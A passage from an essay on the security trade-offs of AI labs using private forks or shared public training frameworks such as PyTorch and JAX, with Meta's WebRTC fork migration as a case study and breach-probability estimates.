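Insiders also have more influence over private code. A malicious employee needs to get a change past only a few colleagues, and nobody outside the lab can notice it later. But the lab knows who its employees are and can check their backgrounds, whereas the maintainer of xz knew Jia Tan only by an online identity.

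The lab also has to find people who can do the work. A reader commenting on Schneier's essay on monoculture said they had never met anyone who could keep up with both Windows and Unix and do a competent job. A private training framework requires expertise in compilers, GPU kernels, communication between machines and secure file handling, and the lab needs at least two people in each area to review each other's work. Those engineers would have less time to secure the network around the training cluster, and a secure network protects the cluster from flaws in any framework.

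### The cost of a private fork

A fork needs fewer engineers at the start, but merging public changes into it can become more work over time. Meta's *Escaping the Fork* (2026) describes this happening to the company's private version of WebRTC, an open-source library for live audio and video. Meta's engineers kept adding features to the fork, and it fell years behind the public version.

Moving back took several years and affected more than 50 uses of the library. The engineers put both versions into the same apps and added a layer of code between the app and the library to choose which one ran, so they could compare them on real users before deleting the old one. The layer took more than 10,000 lines of code, and the engineers modified hundreds of thousands of other lines. The new version fixed vulnerabilities that were still in the old fork.

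Meta now keeps each of its changes to WebRTC in a separate branch, merges them into every new public release and tests the result against the previous version. WebRTC is not a training framework, and few labs have as many engineers as Meta, but a lab's fork of PyTorch faces the same problem of keeping up with public releases. Attackers can also learn from public fixes about flaws the fork still has.

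A fork may block an exploit that depends on one version's memory layout, though not one that uses pickle's normal behavior.

A lab can make a fork safer by removing code. In the five-lab example, suppose all five labs delete the parts of the public framework that contain half of its own flaws, and add nothing. The chance that at least one lab is breached and the chance that all five are breached both fall from 5 to 3.2 percent. The labs could get the same benefit without private forks if the public project offered a reduced version, which outsiders could also test.

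### Two or three public frameworks

The field is already close to the two-framework arrangement, with some labs on PyTorch and others on JAX. The main drawback of this arrangement is that it may divide the reviewers. If each framework got half as much testing as a single one would, each attack would be twice as likely to succeed by Anderson's formula. If that raised each framework's hazard to 10 percent, the chance of at least one breach would be 17.8 percent and the chance of five breaches would be 2.2 percent.

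The actual increase in hazard is probably smaller. Attackers might also divide their efforts, which would bring each framework's hazard back to about 5 percent. And Google pays engineers to develop JAX for its own purposes, so they would not all start reviewing PyTorch if JAX disappeared.

How evenly the labs are split between two frameworks matters more than whether they add a third. If three labs use one framework and two use the other, the chance that at least four of the five are breached is 1.6 percent. If four use one and one uses the other, that chance rises to 5 percent, the same as if all five shared a framework, though the chance that all five are breached is still 1.6 percent. Labs choose a framework for its speed, the chips it supports and the engineers they can hire, so nothing keeps the split even. One or two labs moving from JAX to PyTorch could remove much of the benefit of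 the split while both frameworks still existed.
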